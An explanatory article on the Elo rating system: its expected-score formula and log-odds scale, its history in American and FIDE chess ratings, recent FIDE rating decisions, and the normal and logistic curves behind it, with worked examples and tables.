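# The Elo rating model: predicting results in chess and Go from a rating difference

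## What an Elo rating predicts

The Elo rating system measures the relative strength of players in two-player games such as chess and Go. Each player has a single number, the rating, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result when they meet. The system is named after Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physicist and chess master who began work on it in 1959 for the United States Chess Federation. On the scale chess players use today, a strong club player has a rating near 2000, the grandmaster title requires 2500, and Magnus Carlsen's peak of 2882 is the highest on record.

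Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, defined Elo rating as a numerical system for converting rating differences into scoring probabilities, and scoring percentages back into rating differences. Ratings come from the second conversion, because nobody can measure a chess player's strength directly and people have to infer it from results. A score means little without knowing the opponents' strength, because seven points out of ten is a much greater achievement against grandmasters than against beginners. A rating therefore combines a player's score with the opponents' ratings, which depend in turn on their scores against other players.

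A rating pool is a group of players linked by rated games. Two players in the same pool can compare ratings even if they have never met, because chains of common opponents connect them. Comparing ratings from different pools requires a conversion. *The US Chess Rating system* (Glickman and Doan, 2025) gives the one that the American federation applies to newcomers who already hold a rating from FIDE, the International Chess Federation. A FIDE rating of 2400 becomes 2468, and a FIDE rating of 1600 becomes 1434. Similar players have ended up with different numbers in the two pools, though neither federation has made a mistake.

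### The expected score

A win in chess counts one point, a draw half a point and a loss nothing. A player's expected score in a game is the probability of winning plus half the probability of drawing. It is also the average number of points per game the player would score over a very long series against the same opponent. People often call this the winning probability. That name is accurate enough in Go, where draws almost never happen, but it is wrong in chess, so the lecture notes in University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024) use "points expectation" instead.

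Let D stand for the rating difference, meaning one player's rating minus the opponent's. The formula for the expected score E is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(-D/400))

The Elo model uses only the rating difference to predict a result. It leaves out the players' ages, styles and recent form. It also leaves out which player has the white pieces and moves first, a notable omission in chess.

When a player rated 1800 faces one rated 1600, D is 200 and D/400 is 0.5. Ten to the power -0.5 is 0.316, so E = 1/1.316, or about 0.76. The stronger player should average about 76% of the points. For the weaker player, D is -200, and the same formula gives the remaining 24%.

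| Rating difference | Expected score, stronger player | Expected score, weaker player | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 100 | 64% | 36% | 1.8 to 1 |
| 200 | 76% | 24% | 3.2 to 1 |
| 400 | 91% | 9% | 10 to 1 |

The curve flattens as the gap grows. The first 200 points raise the favourite's expected score from 50% to 76%, the next 200 raise it only to 91%, and no gap brings it to 100%. This S-shaped curve is the logistic curve. Elo started from the normal curve, which has nearly the same shape; according to *Score-Driven Rating System for Sports* (2026), the logistic version was adopted later because it is easier to compute. The choice makes little difference at these gaps. For 100, 200 and 400 points, the logistic formula gives 64%, 76% and 91%, while FIDE's official table (2023), which still follows Elo's original, gives 64%, 76% and 92%.

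An expected score is an average, and results vary widely around it. Before the 1972 world championship match in Reykjavik, Bobby Fischer's rating was 125 points higher than Boris Spassky's. Elo's table gives an expected score of 67% for that gap, or 13.4 points from the twenty games they played. Fischer scored 12.5. The standard deviation, which measures how far chance typically moves the score, is about 2.2 points for a match of that length, so a shortfall of 0.9 is unremarkable. Fischer's score of 62.5% corresponds to a gap of 90 points in the table, but twenty games are too few to distinguish a gap of 90 from a gap of 125.

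### Odds and log-odds

The formula looks simpler in terms of odds. Odds are the probability of an event divided by the probability of its opposite, so a 75% chance means odds of 3 to 1. Dividing one player's expected score by the other's gives

E / (1 - E) = 10^(D/400)

At D = 400 the right-hand side is 10, so the odds are 10 to 1. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, giving 100 to 1 at a gap of 800 and 1,000 to 1 at a gap of 1,200. A gap of 200 gives odds of the square root of ten, or about 3.16, to 1, which is equivalent to the 76% in the worked example.

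A player with a 400-point rating advantage should score ten points for every one the opponent scores. Berg (2020), in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, introduces this rule by writing that the player should be ten times more likely to win. That wording is exact only for games without draws, as Berg in effect concedes later, because the ratio applies to points rather than wins.

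Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The base-ten logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, equals D/400, so a rating is a position on a log-odds scale. In *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026) use a reference player whose rating is zero. Every other player's rating is then 400 times the log-odds of their expected score against the reference player.

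### Why only differences count

Adding 500 to every rating in a pool changes no prediction, because the differences stay the same. Players rated 1800 and 1600 would move to 2300 and 2100, still 200 points apart. Whoever sets up a rating list can therefore put zero anywhere. Elo kept 2000 as the mark of a strong amateur because American players were used to it, and he wanted the numbers high enough that nobody's rating would go negative. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* instead uses a scale with negative ratings.

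The zero point of an Elo scale is arbitrary, so a player rated 2000 is not "twice as strong" as one rated 1000, just as 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10. A 2021 paper on programs for the board game Hex, for example, sets perfect play at zero, so every weaker program has a negative rating.

The 400 in the formula is a choice of unit. If we divide every rating by 400 and remove the 400 from the formula, the 1800 and 1600 players become 4.5 and 4.0, and the stronger one's expected score is still 76%. In *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) describe the scaling factor as a way to put ratings in a range that people grasp easily.

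The particular value suits an old chess habit. American players already sorted themselves into classes 200 points wide, and a gap of that size still goes by the name of class interval. The University at Buffalo notes point out that an expected score of 75% requires odds of 3 to 1, and that the base-ten logarithm of 3 is 0.477, which is nearly one half. With 400 in the formula, then, one class interval comes out close to a round 75%. (The exact gap for 75% is 191 points.)

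Elo ratings measure only relative strength, so if every player in a pool improved by the same amount, no rating would change. Ben-Moshe and Genesove argue that something similar happened in chess after 2020, when much stronger analysis software became free to everyone. The share of draws rose by about four percentage points, while the distribution of ratings hardly changed.

### Wins, draws and losses behind one score

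The Elo formula gives a player's expected score but not the probability of a draw, so the same expected score can correspond to different mixes of wins, draws and losses. A player who scores 75 points in 100 games may have won 75 and lost 25, won 60, drawn 30 and lost 10, or won 50 and drawn 50. In general, if E is the expected score and d is the probability of a draw, the player wins with probability E - d/2 and loses with probability 1 - E - d/2.

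In practice, the mixture of wins, draws and losses depends on how good the players are. Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, fitted separate curves for White's and Black's wins to 7.7 million games from FIDE's records. For a favourite with a 200-point advantage who plays White half the time, the curves give 65% wins, 21% draws and 14% losses if the two players' ratings average 1800, and 54%, 37% and 9% if they average 2400. The expected scores, 76% and 72%, differ much less than the mixtures do. For a player who must win the last game to catch the tournament leader, the chance of winning matters more than the expected score.

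### Correcting a rating after a result

Players improve and decline, and one rule keeps their ratings up to date:

R' = R + K(S - E)

R is the old rating and R' is the new one. S is the actual score and E is the expected score, each added up over all the games being rated. The federation sets K, the K-factor, which determines how far one result moves a rating.

Elo gave the example of Lajos Portisch, a Hungarian grandmaster who entered the 1975 Wijk aan Zee tournament with a rating of 2635. His expected scores against his fifteen opponents added up to 9.66 points, and he scored 10.5. With K = 10, his new rating was 2635 + 10 × (10.5 - 9.66) = 2643.4.

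A player whose rating is too low will tend to score above expectation and gain points until the rating is accurate. Once the predictions are right on average, gains and losses cancel in the long run. But as Ben-Moshe and Genesove note, ratings drift wherever real average scores differ from E, the score the formula predicts. A favourite who averages 72% in games where the formula gives 76% will lose 0.04 × K points per game, on average, without becoming weaker.

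### What the formula takes for granted

The formula can be this short because it assumes a lot, starting with the idea that one number is enough to describe each player. In *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) identify as crucial the assumption that the chance of winning depends primarily on a single quantity, the player's skill. The formula therefore can't account for a player who does well against attackers and badly against patient defenders.

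Because the model gives each player a single rating, it also rules out cycles. If A is rated above B and B above C, then A must be the favourite against C. A game in which this always holds is transitive. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard example of a game that is not transitive, since each choice beats one of the others and loses to the third. Hamilton and colleagues prove that without transitivity the estimated ratings depend on who happens to play whom.

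The model also requires rating differences to add up. Suppose a 1400 player joins the 1800 and 1600 players of the worked example. Each 200-point difference gives the stronger player odds of 3.16 to 1. The two odds multiply to 10 to 1, so the 1800 player must score 91% against the 1400 player. Games with this property are called additive, and Bertrand and colleagues stress that additivity is a stronger requirement than transitivity. If the 1800 player scored only 80% against the 1400 player, the three players would still have a clear order, but the model's prediction would be wrong.

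The model also uses the same curve at every level, so a player rated 2400 has the same expected score against one rated 2200 as a player rated 1800 has against one rated 1600. Milvang's figures of 72% and 76% suggest that this is at best approximately true.

Finally, comparing ratings from different years or pools assumes that a point represents the same difference in strength in each. The American conversion gives some reason to doubt this. Below 2000, it turns a FIDE gap of 200 points into 313, yet Glickman and Doan use the same logistic formula with the same constant of 400. Two players with FIDE ratings of 1800 and 1600 therefore have expected scores of 76% and 24% on the FIDE scale, and 86% and 14% on the American one. These predictions cannot both be right, but the fault may lie in the conversion, which is only a rough way to assign starting ratings.

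## How chess came to use Elo ratings

The American federation and FIDE have separate rating lists because they adopted Elo's system ten years apart. The American federation already had a rating list when it adopted the system, and several of that list's features remain in today's chess ratings.

### Rating systems before Elo

In 1933 the Correspondence Chess League of America, whose members played by post, became the first national organisation to use numerical ratings. Anton Hoesslinger published the Ingo system in 1948. It was the first rating system with much influence on international chess, and the West German federation used it until 1992. Lower ratings were better. After each tournament, a player's new rating was the average rating of the field, minus one point for every percentage point the player scored above 50%, or plus one for every percentage point below. A player who scored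 75% in a field averaging 120 therefore received a rating of 95.

Kenneth Harkness, the US federation's business manager, devised the American system. The federation started using it in 1950 and published its first list that November, with Reuben Fine first at 2817 and Samuel Reshevsky second at 2770. Harkness's formula was much like Ingo's, except that higher numbers meant stronger players and each percentage point was worth ten rating points. For example, if a player rated 1600 scores 2.5 out of 11 against opponents averaging 1850, the score is 22.7%, which is 27.3 percentage points below half, so the new rating is 1850 - 273 = 1577. The calculation does not use the old rating.

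In Britain, Richard Clarke published a system in 1958 that gave each player a value for every game. A win counted as the opponent's grade plus 50, a loss as the opponent's grade minus 50, and a draw as the opponent's grade. If a player graded 160 beat one graded 140, the winner recorded 190 and the loser 110. The average of these values over at least 30 games became the player's next grade.

All three systems combined a percentage score with the strength of the opposition. Elo thought they had lasted because their ranking lists mostly agreed with the opinions of knowledgeable players.

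### Losing points with a perfect score

Elo objected that nobody had derived these formulas from first principles, so they could contain hidden assumptions that were false. One such assumption in Harkness's formula is easy to expose with a match, where the "field" is a single opponent. If a player rated 2600 wins every game against a player rated 2000, the score is 100%, which is 50 percentage points above half. The winner's new rating is therefore 2000 + 500 = 2500, a loss of 100 points, and the loser's is 2600 - 500 = 2100, a gain of 100 points.

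The hidden assumption is that expected scores rise in a straight line. Under Harkness's formula, a player keeps the same rating only by scoring 50% plus one percentage point for every ten points of rating difference. Past 500 points that is impossible:

| Rating difference | Score needed to keep the rating (Harkness) | Expected score (Elo) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 64% |
| 200 | 70% | 76% |
| 400 | 90% | 91% |
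| 500 | 100% | 95% |
| 600 | 110% | 97% |

Up to a gap of 400 points, the two columns never differ by more than about six percentage points, which probably explains why the system worked well enough for a decade. But even these smaller errors could lower the rating of a player who did better than expected. Elo's formula gives the 1600 player in the earlier example an expected score of about 19% against opponents rated 1850, or 2.1 points from eleven games. The player scored 2.5 and still lost 23 rating points under Harkness's formula.

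British graders avoided the worst of this by treating any gap wider than 40 grading points as exactly 40. A win over a much weaker player then counted as 10 points more than the winner's own grade, so a win could never lower the winner's grade. But a favourite never needed more than 90% to hold a grade, however weak the opposition, so a player who could score 98% against beginners would keep raising their grade by playing them.

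### The committee of 1959

In 1959 Jerry Spann, the US federation's president, appointed a committee, chaired by Elo, to review the rating system. The other members were Eric Marchand, a mathematician, and Guthrie McClain, a statistician, who both played in tournaments. Elo came to see rating as a measurement problem. The theory for such problems was already more than a century old, but no chess system had used it. He worked out his formula from that theory, using the results that had accumulated under Harkness's system, and the federation approved the formula at a meeting in St. Louis in 1960.

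At almost the same time in Australia, Gyorgy Karoly and Roger Cook worked out a similar system on their own, for the chess association of New South Wales.

Elo called his system the USCF Rating System or the International Rating System until his 1978 book, when he gave in to common usage and called it by his own name. He did not claim that it was very precise. In 1962 he compared rating a player to measuring the position of a cork bobbing in rough water, using a yardstick tied to a rope swaying in the wind.

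### Why the numbers look the way they do

Elo replaced the formula but kept the 2000 mark and the 200-point classes. American players had learned what the ratings meant over ten years of publication, and a new scale would have made those ratings obsolete without predicting results any better.

The American federation still uses the classes: an expert has a rating from 2000 to 2199, a class A player from 1800 to 1999, a class B player from 1600 to 1799, and so on down. Elo gave the width of a class a statistical meaning. He made 200 points the standard deviation of a player's performances, which is the typical amount by which the player does better or worse than usual on a given day. The theory then determines how often a player should beat someone one class below.

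### FIDE adopts the system

Fred Cramer, president of the US federation and its delegate to FIDE during the 1960s, pressed the world body to adopt Elo's ratings. Some people in international chess thought ratings unnecessary or unsuited to the game, and some doubted that anyone could devise a workable system. FIDE still adopted Elo's system in 1970, and Max Euwe, a former world champion who had just become FIDE's president, oversaw its introduction.

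When the first list was calculated, nobody's opponents had ratings yet, so James Warren, a member of the American rating committee, wrote a computer program that found a set of ratings consistent with one another. Bobby Fischer had the highest rating. Elo then did FIDE's calculations himself until the mid-1980s, which was feasible because the list had fewer than 2,000 players.

### What ratings came to decide

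FIDE wanted ratings partly as an objective basis for awarding titles. The title of international master, one step below grandmaster, now requires a rating of 2400. Both titles also require norms, which are strong results in tournaments against titled opponents. Norms depend on ratings too, because the same score is a better result against higher-rated opponents.

Organisers also use ratings to pair players. Most large tournaments follow the Swiss system, in which players meet opponents with the same score so far. Organisers rank the players in each score group by rating, then usually pair the top half with the bottom half.

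A high rating can also make a player ineligible for an event. FIDE (2026) opened that year's World Amateur Rapid and Blitz Championships, in Abuja, only to players rated under 2300. FIDE also sorts elite tournaments into categories by the average rating of the field. Each category spans 25 points, starting at 2251 for category 1, so a category 20 event has an average between 2726 and 2750. An organiser who wants a high category has to invite highly rated players.

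Players have reasons to care about the rating itself, because much depends on it. The clearest example is the Candidates Tournament, whose winner earns a match for the world championship. FIDE's *Changes to qualification paths for the Candidates Tournament* reserved one place in the 2026 tournament for the player with the highest average rating over six months. FIDE chose an average so that nobody could take the place through a "last chance" tournament in December.

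Players could still choose their opponents. In September 2025 the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, who needed more rated games to be eligible for the place, entered state championships in which he was far stronger than anyone else. *October 2025 FIDE Ratings* (2025) reports that his wins took him back to 2816, a peak he had reached ten years earlier, and provoked FIDE into changing its rules. ChessBase's *FIDE changes rating regulations* reports that players rated 2650 and above can no longer count any opponent more than 400 points below them as exactly 400 below.

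Nakamura had broken no rule, and his rating may well have been a fair estimate of his strength. The problem was that ratings were designed to predict results, but players were now being rewarded for having high ones.

### National federations and online sites

Many national federations followed FIDE, some of them slowly. In the early 1990s, the Deutsche Wertungszahl, which uses Elo's method, replaced West Germany's Ingo system. England's federation replaced Clarke's grades with monthly ratings on a modified Elo system in July 2020. Players still use the old grading scale when they call an opening the "150 Attack", meaning that it is supposedly simple enough for someone graded 150 to handle.

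A common conversion multiplied the English grade by 7.5 and added 700, so a grade of 150 became a rating of 1825. Such formulas are rough and go out of date. An old rule of thumb put American ratings 50 to 100 points above FIDE ratings, but after FIDE raised its lower ratings in 2024, Glickman and Doan's conversion now puts weaker players' American ratings below their FIDE ratings.

Ratings from websites are even harder to compare with FIDE's. The Internet Chess Club uses Elo's system, but Chess.com uses Glicko, a later method by the statistician Mark Glickman, and Lichess uses its successor, Glicko-2. The sites also have different members, who mostly play much faster games than the ones that count towards FIDE's classical ratings. A player rated 1900 on one site and 1700 on another has not necessarily played better on the first.

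### Decisions and proposals in 2026

In July 2026 FIDE removed the place awarded by rating from the 2028 Candidates Tournament. Two of the tournament's eight places will go to players from each of four routes: the Grand Swiss tournament, the World Cup, the FIDE Circuit, which ranks players on their tournament results over two years, and the new Total Chess World Championship Tour. FIDE said it wanted qualification to depend entirely on competitive performance. It did not argue that ratings were inaccurate, and a rating leader can protect even an accurate rating by not playing.

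Ratings still help players get into qualifying events. Norway Chess, which organises the Total Chess series, allotted 12 of the 24 places in the 2026 pilot event by FIDE standard rating, nine from the January list and three from the June list.

The second development concerns Chess960, in which the pieces on the back rank start in a shuffled order. Fischer devised it in the 1990s to reduce the role of memorised openings and give more room to creativity. *Shuffle the back rank, keep the score* (Hindustan Times, October 2026) reported that the variant would get an official FIDE rating. *Main decisions of the FIDE General Assembly 2026*, a press release reprinted by ChessBase (2026), also reported that delegates in Samarkand had approved plans for one.

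FIDE's formal records are less definite. Neither the list of 22 decisions that FIDE (2026) published from that assembly nor the list from the FIDE Council's meeting of 24 November 2026 includes anything about a Chess960 rating. For now, it is safest to treat the rating as a plan.

A separate rating for Chess960 makes sense under Elo's model, because a player who relies on opening preparation may be weaker at Chess960 than at ordinary chess. FIDE agreed with the private organiser Freestyle Chess to hold the first official world championship in the format in February 2026. Freestyle Chess had already published its own rating list. TarjeiJS reported in *Magnus Carlsen Hits 2900 As Freestyle Chess Introduces New Ratings* that Carlsen led the list with 2909. That is 27 points above his best FIDE rating, but the two ratings come from different player pools and different games, so the gap doesn't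 show which game he plays better.

The third idea, by contrast, would merge the separate ratings that FIDE keeps for classical chess, rapid and blitz, which is the fastest. The Total Chess series combines three speeds of play in one championship, and its organisers want a single rating to match. ChessBase's *Total Chess proposes unified rating system* (2026) credits the formula to the researcher Mehmet Mars Seven, working with Norway Chess. The formula combines a player's three FIDE ratings into one, and the first ranking had Carlsen ahead of Nakamura and Nodirbek Abdusattorov. Testing and public consultation are to follow. The proposal is not FIDE's, and the Council's November decisions do not include it.

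A merged rating may be a reasonable way to rank all-round players, but it cannot predict results at each time control as separate Elo ratings can. Suppose, for illustration, that the merged rating is a simple average. One player is rated 2800 in classical, 2700 in rapid and 2600 in blitz, and another is rated 2700 in all three. Both average 2700, which would make every game between them even. Their separate ratings give the first player an expected score of 64% in a classical game and 36% in a blitz game.

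## Where the S-shaped curve comes from

A chess federation needs a curve to turn a rating difference into an expected score. Elo derived his by assuming that a player's form varies the way measurement errors do. Thirty years earlier, the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo had derived a slightly different curve from an assumption about odds. The two curves are so similar that even specialists have been mistaken about which one FIDE uses.

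### Good days and bad days

Elo started from the fact that the stronger player does not always win. He imagined that in every game each player produces a performance, a number on the rating scale that sums up the player's decisions at the board, and that the player with the higher number wins. Nobody can observe these numbers. Elo assumed that each player's performances vary around that player's average according to the normal distribution, a bell-shaped curve, with a standard deviation of 200 points. About two-thirds of a normal distribution lies within one standard deviation of its average, so a player rated 1800 would perform between 1600 and 2000 in about two games out of three.

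The curve follows in four steps:

1. When two players meet, the difference between their performances also follows a normal distribution, and its average is the rating difference D.
2. If the performances are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up. The variance of the difference is 200² + 200² = 80,000, so its standard deviation is 200√2, or 282.84.
3. The stronger player comes out ahead whenever the difference is above zero. Zero lies D/282.84 standard deviations below the average.
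4. The expected score is the share of the normal distribution that lies above that point:

E = Φ(D/282.84)

Φ(z) usually denotes the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point z standard deviations above the average. By symmetry, it is also the share above a point z standard deviations below the average. It has no simple formula, so statistics textbooks print its values in a table.

Elo's example was a rating difference of 160. Dividing 160 by 282.84 gives 0.566, for which the textbook table gives 0.7143. The stronger player should therefore score 71% and the weaker one 29%. (Strictly, this is the chance of the better performance, not of a win. Elo counted a draw as half a win and half a loss, on the grounds that an outright win takes a clear margin and that either player could claim the cases in between.)

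The American psychologist Louis Thurstone had published the same model in 1927, for sensations instead of chess players. In his model, a person perceives the strength of each of two things with some random error and prefers whichever seems stronger (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*). If the errors are normally distributed, the chance of preferring one to the other follows Elo's curve.

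The derivation uses the same standard deviation for every player, although some players are surely more erratic than others. Elo replied that this matters little. Suppose one player's standard deviation is twice the other's, and the two still average 200. The standard deviation of the difference rises only from 283 to 298, and the stronger player's expected score at a gap of 200 points falls from 76% to 75%. But Elo's reply does not cover two unusually steady players. If each had a standard deviation of 100, the stronger would be expected to score 92% at the same gap.

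Elo justified the bell shape with the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent quantities is close to normal even if the quantities themselves are not. This is a good argument for treating a player's average performance over a tournament as normal, but a weaker one for a single game, which is what the curve predicts. Elo also knew that large errors occur in long series of scientific measurements more often than the normal distribution predicts.

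### Odds that multiply

Zermelo, better known for his work on set theory, took a different approach in a paper that some writers date to 1928 and others to 1929. He gave each player a positive number s, the player's strength, and set the probability that A beats B at

s_A / (s_A + s_B)

A player of strength 3 therefore beats a player of strength 1 three times out of four. According to *Extreme Score Distributions in Countable-Outcome Round-Robin Tournaments of Equally Strong Players* (2026), Zermelo applied the model to the New York tournament of 1924 using maximum likelihood, which chooses the strengths that make the actual results most probable. It follows from the algebra in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) that, at these strengths, each player's expected number of wins equals the actual number.

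Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, calls Zermelo's paper "far ahead of its time" and says the field was then mostly inactive for about 25 years. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently found the same model while comparing treatments in experiments, and it is now named after them. Another rediscovery followed in 1957.

The formula follows from the simple rule that odds multiply along a chain of players. The British statistician I. J. Good proposed this rule in *On the Marking of Chess-Players* (1955), while looking for a marking system that was easy to apply and had some theory behind it. If A scores 60% against B, A's odds are 1.5 to 1. If B scores two-thirds against C, B's odds are 2 to 1. A's odds against C must then be 3 to 1, which means a score of 75%.

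To get from this rule to the logistic curve:

1. Pick any player Z as a reference, and let each player's strength s be that player's odds against Z.
2. A's odds against B are A's odds against Z multiplied by Z's odds against B. That is s_A × (1/s_B), or s_A/s_B.
3. Odds of s_A/s_B correspond to a probability of s_A/(s_A + s_B), which is the Bradley-Terry model.
4. Define a player's rating as R = 400 × log₁₀(s). The odds s_A/s_B then equal 10^(D/400).
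5. Converting these odds back into a probability gives the logistic formula, E = 1/(1 + 10^(-D/400)).

Only the fourth step involves a choice of scale. Bradley and Terry recommended taking logarithms too. *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* quotes their remark that the logarithms of the strengths "occur on a linear scale", where the difference between two players can be read directly.

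### Reasons to expect the rule

The rule that odds multiply needs justification, because it doesn't follow from the laws of chess. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth collect several arguments for it. In one, which Jech published in 1983, we can compare A and C only through their games with B. If A beats B and B beats C, we count A as having beaten C. If A loses to B and B loses to C, we count C as the winner. In all other cases we suspend judgment. With the figures above, A "beats" C with probability 0.6 × 0.667 = 0.4, and C "beats" A with probability 0.4 × 0.333 = 0.133, so the odds are again 3 to 1. Jech called this the only correct way to compare records in an incomplete tournament, which Hamilton, Tawn and Firth find "a little bold". The argument concerns how to judge A and C on indirect evidence, and doesn't establish what would happen if they played each other.

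Bühlmann and Huber gave an argument in 1963 that suits chess better, because tournaments rank players by total points. Suppose the totals contain everything that the results can tell us about strength, so that it makes no difference whom a player beat. Now take three players, and let A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. If we reverse all three results, each player still has one win. Since the totals are the same, the two sets of results must be equally probable:

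P(A beats B) × P(B beats C) × P(C beats A) = P(B beats A) × P(C beats B) × P(A beats C)

Rearranging this equation gives Good's rule. So anyone who thinks a tournament table should depend on points alone has a reason to like the logistic curve, though this preference about scoring is not evidence about players.

The University at Buffalo notes contain a third argument, a model of a contest in which odds would multiply. The notes describe a bowler against a batsman, but the model also fits a crude version of chess. On each turn, each player either finds a good move or misses it. The game continues if both succeed or both fail, and ends the first time one succeeds and the other fails.

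Suppose A finds a good move 80% of the time and B 60%, and a player wins by finding one on a turn when the other doesn't. On any turn, A wins with probability 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 and B with probability 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, so A's odds of winning are 2.67 to 1. This equals A's odds of finding a good move (4 to 1) divided by B's (1.5 to 1). A single slip rarely decides a real game, but the odds of winning still depend only on this ratio if a player has to get two slips ahead, which squares it, or three, which cubes it. A more serious problem is that the model keeps each player's chance of finding a good move fixed throughout the game. In chess, good moves are easier to find in some positions than in others, and strong opponents try to create the difficult ones.

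The same notes list five common-sense requirements for a formula, for instance that equally good players should each score 50%. The logistic formula and a formula built from the normal curve both meet all five, so the requirements are too mild to rule either one out.

### Random performances that give the logistic curve

The logistic curve also fits Elo's picture of competing performances, provided that the performances are not normally distributed. The easiest case is the exponential distribution, which describes the waiting time for an event that is equally likely to happen at any moment. Suppose each player's performance is the time before they blunder, and A lasts three hours on average and B one hour. A then blunders at a rate of one-third per hour and B at a rate of one per hour, so B blunders first with probability 1/(1 + 1/3), or 75%. In general, as in the Bradley-Terry model, A outlasts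 B with probability s_A/(s_A + s_B), where s is a player's average time.

When performances are added and subtracted like ratings, the standard choice is the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. If both players' performances follow Gumbel distributions of the same width, the probability that A's is higher follows the logistic curve exactly. The Weibull and Fréchet distributions also give the Bradley-Terry model. Logistically distributed performances do not quite produce this curve, because the difference between two of them is not logistic.

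In 1967, Thompson and Singh proposed a way to choose between these distributions by treating a sensation as the result of many small stimuli. If the sensation is the average of the stimuli, it has a normal distribution, which leads to Thurstone's model. If it is the largest of them, it typically has a Gumbel distribution, which leads to the Bradley-Terry model. In chess, the normal curve would then suit a game that depends on the average quality of a player's moves, and the logistic curve would suit one that depends on the single best idea or, by symmetry, the single worst mistake. Most players could name games of all three kinds, so this argument doesn't settle which curve suits chess better.

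### How far apart the curves are

Elo compared the two curves in the last chapter of his book, together with a straight line:

| Rating difference | Normal | Logistic | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.8% | 64.0% | 62.5% |
| 200 | 76.0% | 76.0% | 75.0% |
| 300 | 85.6% | 84.9% | 87.5% |
| 400 | 92.3% | 90.9% | 93.8% |
| 500 | 96.1% | 94.7% | 93.8% |
| 600 | 98.3% | 96.9% | 93.8% |

(The 92.3% seems to be a slip. A standard deviation of 282.84 gives 92.1%, and Elo himself used 92.07% elsewhere in the chapter.)

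The normal and logistic curves are practically the same for rating differences up to 200 points. Beyond that, the logistic curve predicts a higher score for the weaker player. At 600 points it predicts 3.1%, nearly twice the 1.7% on the normal curve. The relative gap keeps widening because each further 200 points multiplies the stronger player's odds by 3.16 on the logistic curve, but by an increasingly large factor on the normal curve.

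The logistic and normal curves also give different predictions for a chain of players. Suppose A scores 90% against B, and B scores 90% against C. With the logistic curve, the odds multiply, so 9 to 1 times 9 to 1 gives 81 to 1, and A's expected score against C is 98.8%. With the normal curve, the gaps in standard deviations add, and A's expected score is 99.5%.

The normal and logistic curves agree so closely at 200 points partly by luck. At that gap the normal curve gives odds of 3.170 to 1, and the square root of ten is 3.162. Elo noticed this "fortuitous numerical relation" and let each 200 points multiply the logistic odds by √10, which is why the formula contains 400. An exact match at 200 points would require a constant of about 399.

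The choice between the two curves makes virtually no difference when analysing paired comparisons, according to 1992 work by the statistician Hal Stern. Glickman cites this work in a guide quoted by clp, a contributor to the statistics forum Cross Validated, and suggests that most chess organisations prefer the logistic curve because the mathematics is easier.

### The straight line

The straight line in Elo's table has the equation

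E = 1/2 + D/800

Elo offered a straight line as an approximation to the S-shaped curve for organisers who worked out ratings by hand, and the American chess federation used it for a time. For rating differences between -300 and 300, the line stays within about three percentage points of both the normal and logistic curves. Past 400 points, it gives expected scores above 100%.

With the American K-factor of 32, a win against an opponent rated D points lower earned 16 - 0.04 × D points, which is 8 points for D = 200 and nothing for D = 400. At D = 500 the winner would lose 4 points, the same flaw that had discredited Harkness's formula. The federation avoided this by treating any gap above 350 as 350, so the last three entries in the straight-line column are all 93.8%. Every win over a player rated at least 350 points lower then earned 2 points, so favourites could gain points by playing beginners,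 as they could under the British limit of 40 grading points.

The line also requires the difference between two performances to be equally likely to take any value within a fixed range, and never to fall outside it. Elo objected that no natural phenomenon behaves like that. Two independent performances with the same distribution around each player's average cannot produce such a difference, whatever that distribution is.

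### Elo's four-player experiment

Elo saw that it would be circular to test whether the normal or the logistic curve is more accurate by comparing each with the results of rated games, because the ratings already depend on one of the curves.

His solution uses four players, W, X, Y and Z, each rated 200 points below the one before. These three gaps must be accurate, but it doesn't matter which curve produced the ratings, since both predict a score of 76% at a gap of 200. W then plays Y and X plays Z, at gaps of 400 points, and W plays Z at a gap of 600. The curves' predictions differ at these larger gaps, so the scores should show which curve is better.

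The trouble is the number of games. Elo calculated how far apart the two predictions would be, and how much chance alone would typically move the score:

| Gap | Games | Difference between predictions | Standard deviation of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 100 | 1.16 points | 2.7 points |
| 600 | 100 | 1.36 points | 1.3 points |
| 400 | 1,000 | 11.6 points | 8.6 points |
| 600 | 1,000 | 13.6 points | 4.1 points |

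In a match of 100 games at a rating gap of 400, the normal curve predicts that W scores 92.1 points against Y, and the logistic curve predicts 90.9. Chance moves the score by more than twice that difference, so the result would give almost no evidence about which curve is more accurate. At a gap of 600, the difference is about equal to the chance variation, which is still not enough to tell the curves apart.

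A thousand games would separate the curves well at a gap of 600 points but not at 400. Elo's figures imply that a difference of two standard deviations would take about 360 games at 600 points and about 2,200 at 400. Both numbers are optimistic, because the 200-point gaps would not be known exactly. After 1,000 games between neighbours such as W and X, chance would still leave their gap uncertain by 12 or 13 points.

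No four people could play that many games without getting better or worse along the way, so Elo proposed composite players, assembled statistically from shorter matches between many people. When he wrote, there were too few reliable games between players so far apart in strength. Records now contain millions of games, but using their ratings brings back the circularity problem.

### Which curve FIDE uses

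In the second edition of his book, in 1986, Elo reported that both the American federation and FIDE had computerised their ratings using the logistic formula. The American federation still uses it. For FIDE, the printed tables point the other way. FIDE's regulations, in force since March 2024, contain a table that converts rating differences into expected scores, rounded to whole percentages. At wide gaps it is easy to compare with the two tables in Elo's book:

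| Expected score | FIDE's current table | Elo's normal table | Elo's logistic table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 392–411 | 392–411 | 413–436 |
| 98% | 560–619 | 560–619 | 637–726 |
| 99% | 620–735 | 620–735 | 727–920 |

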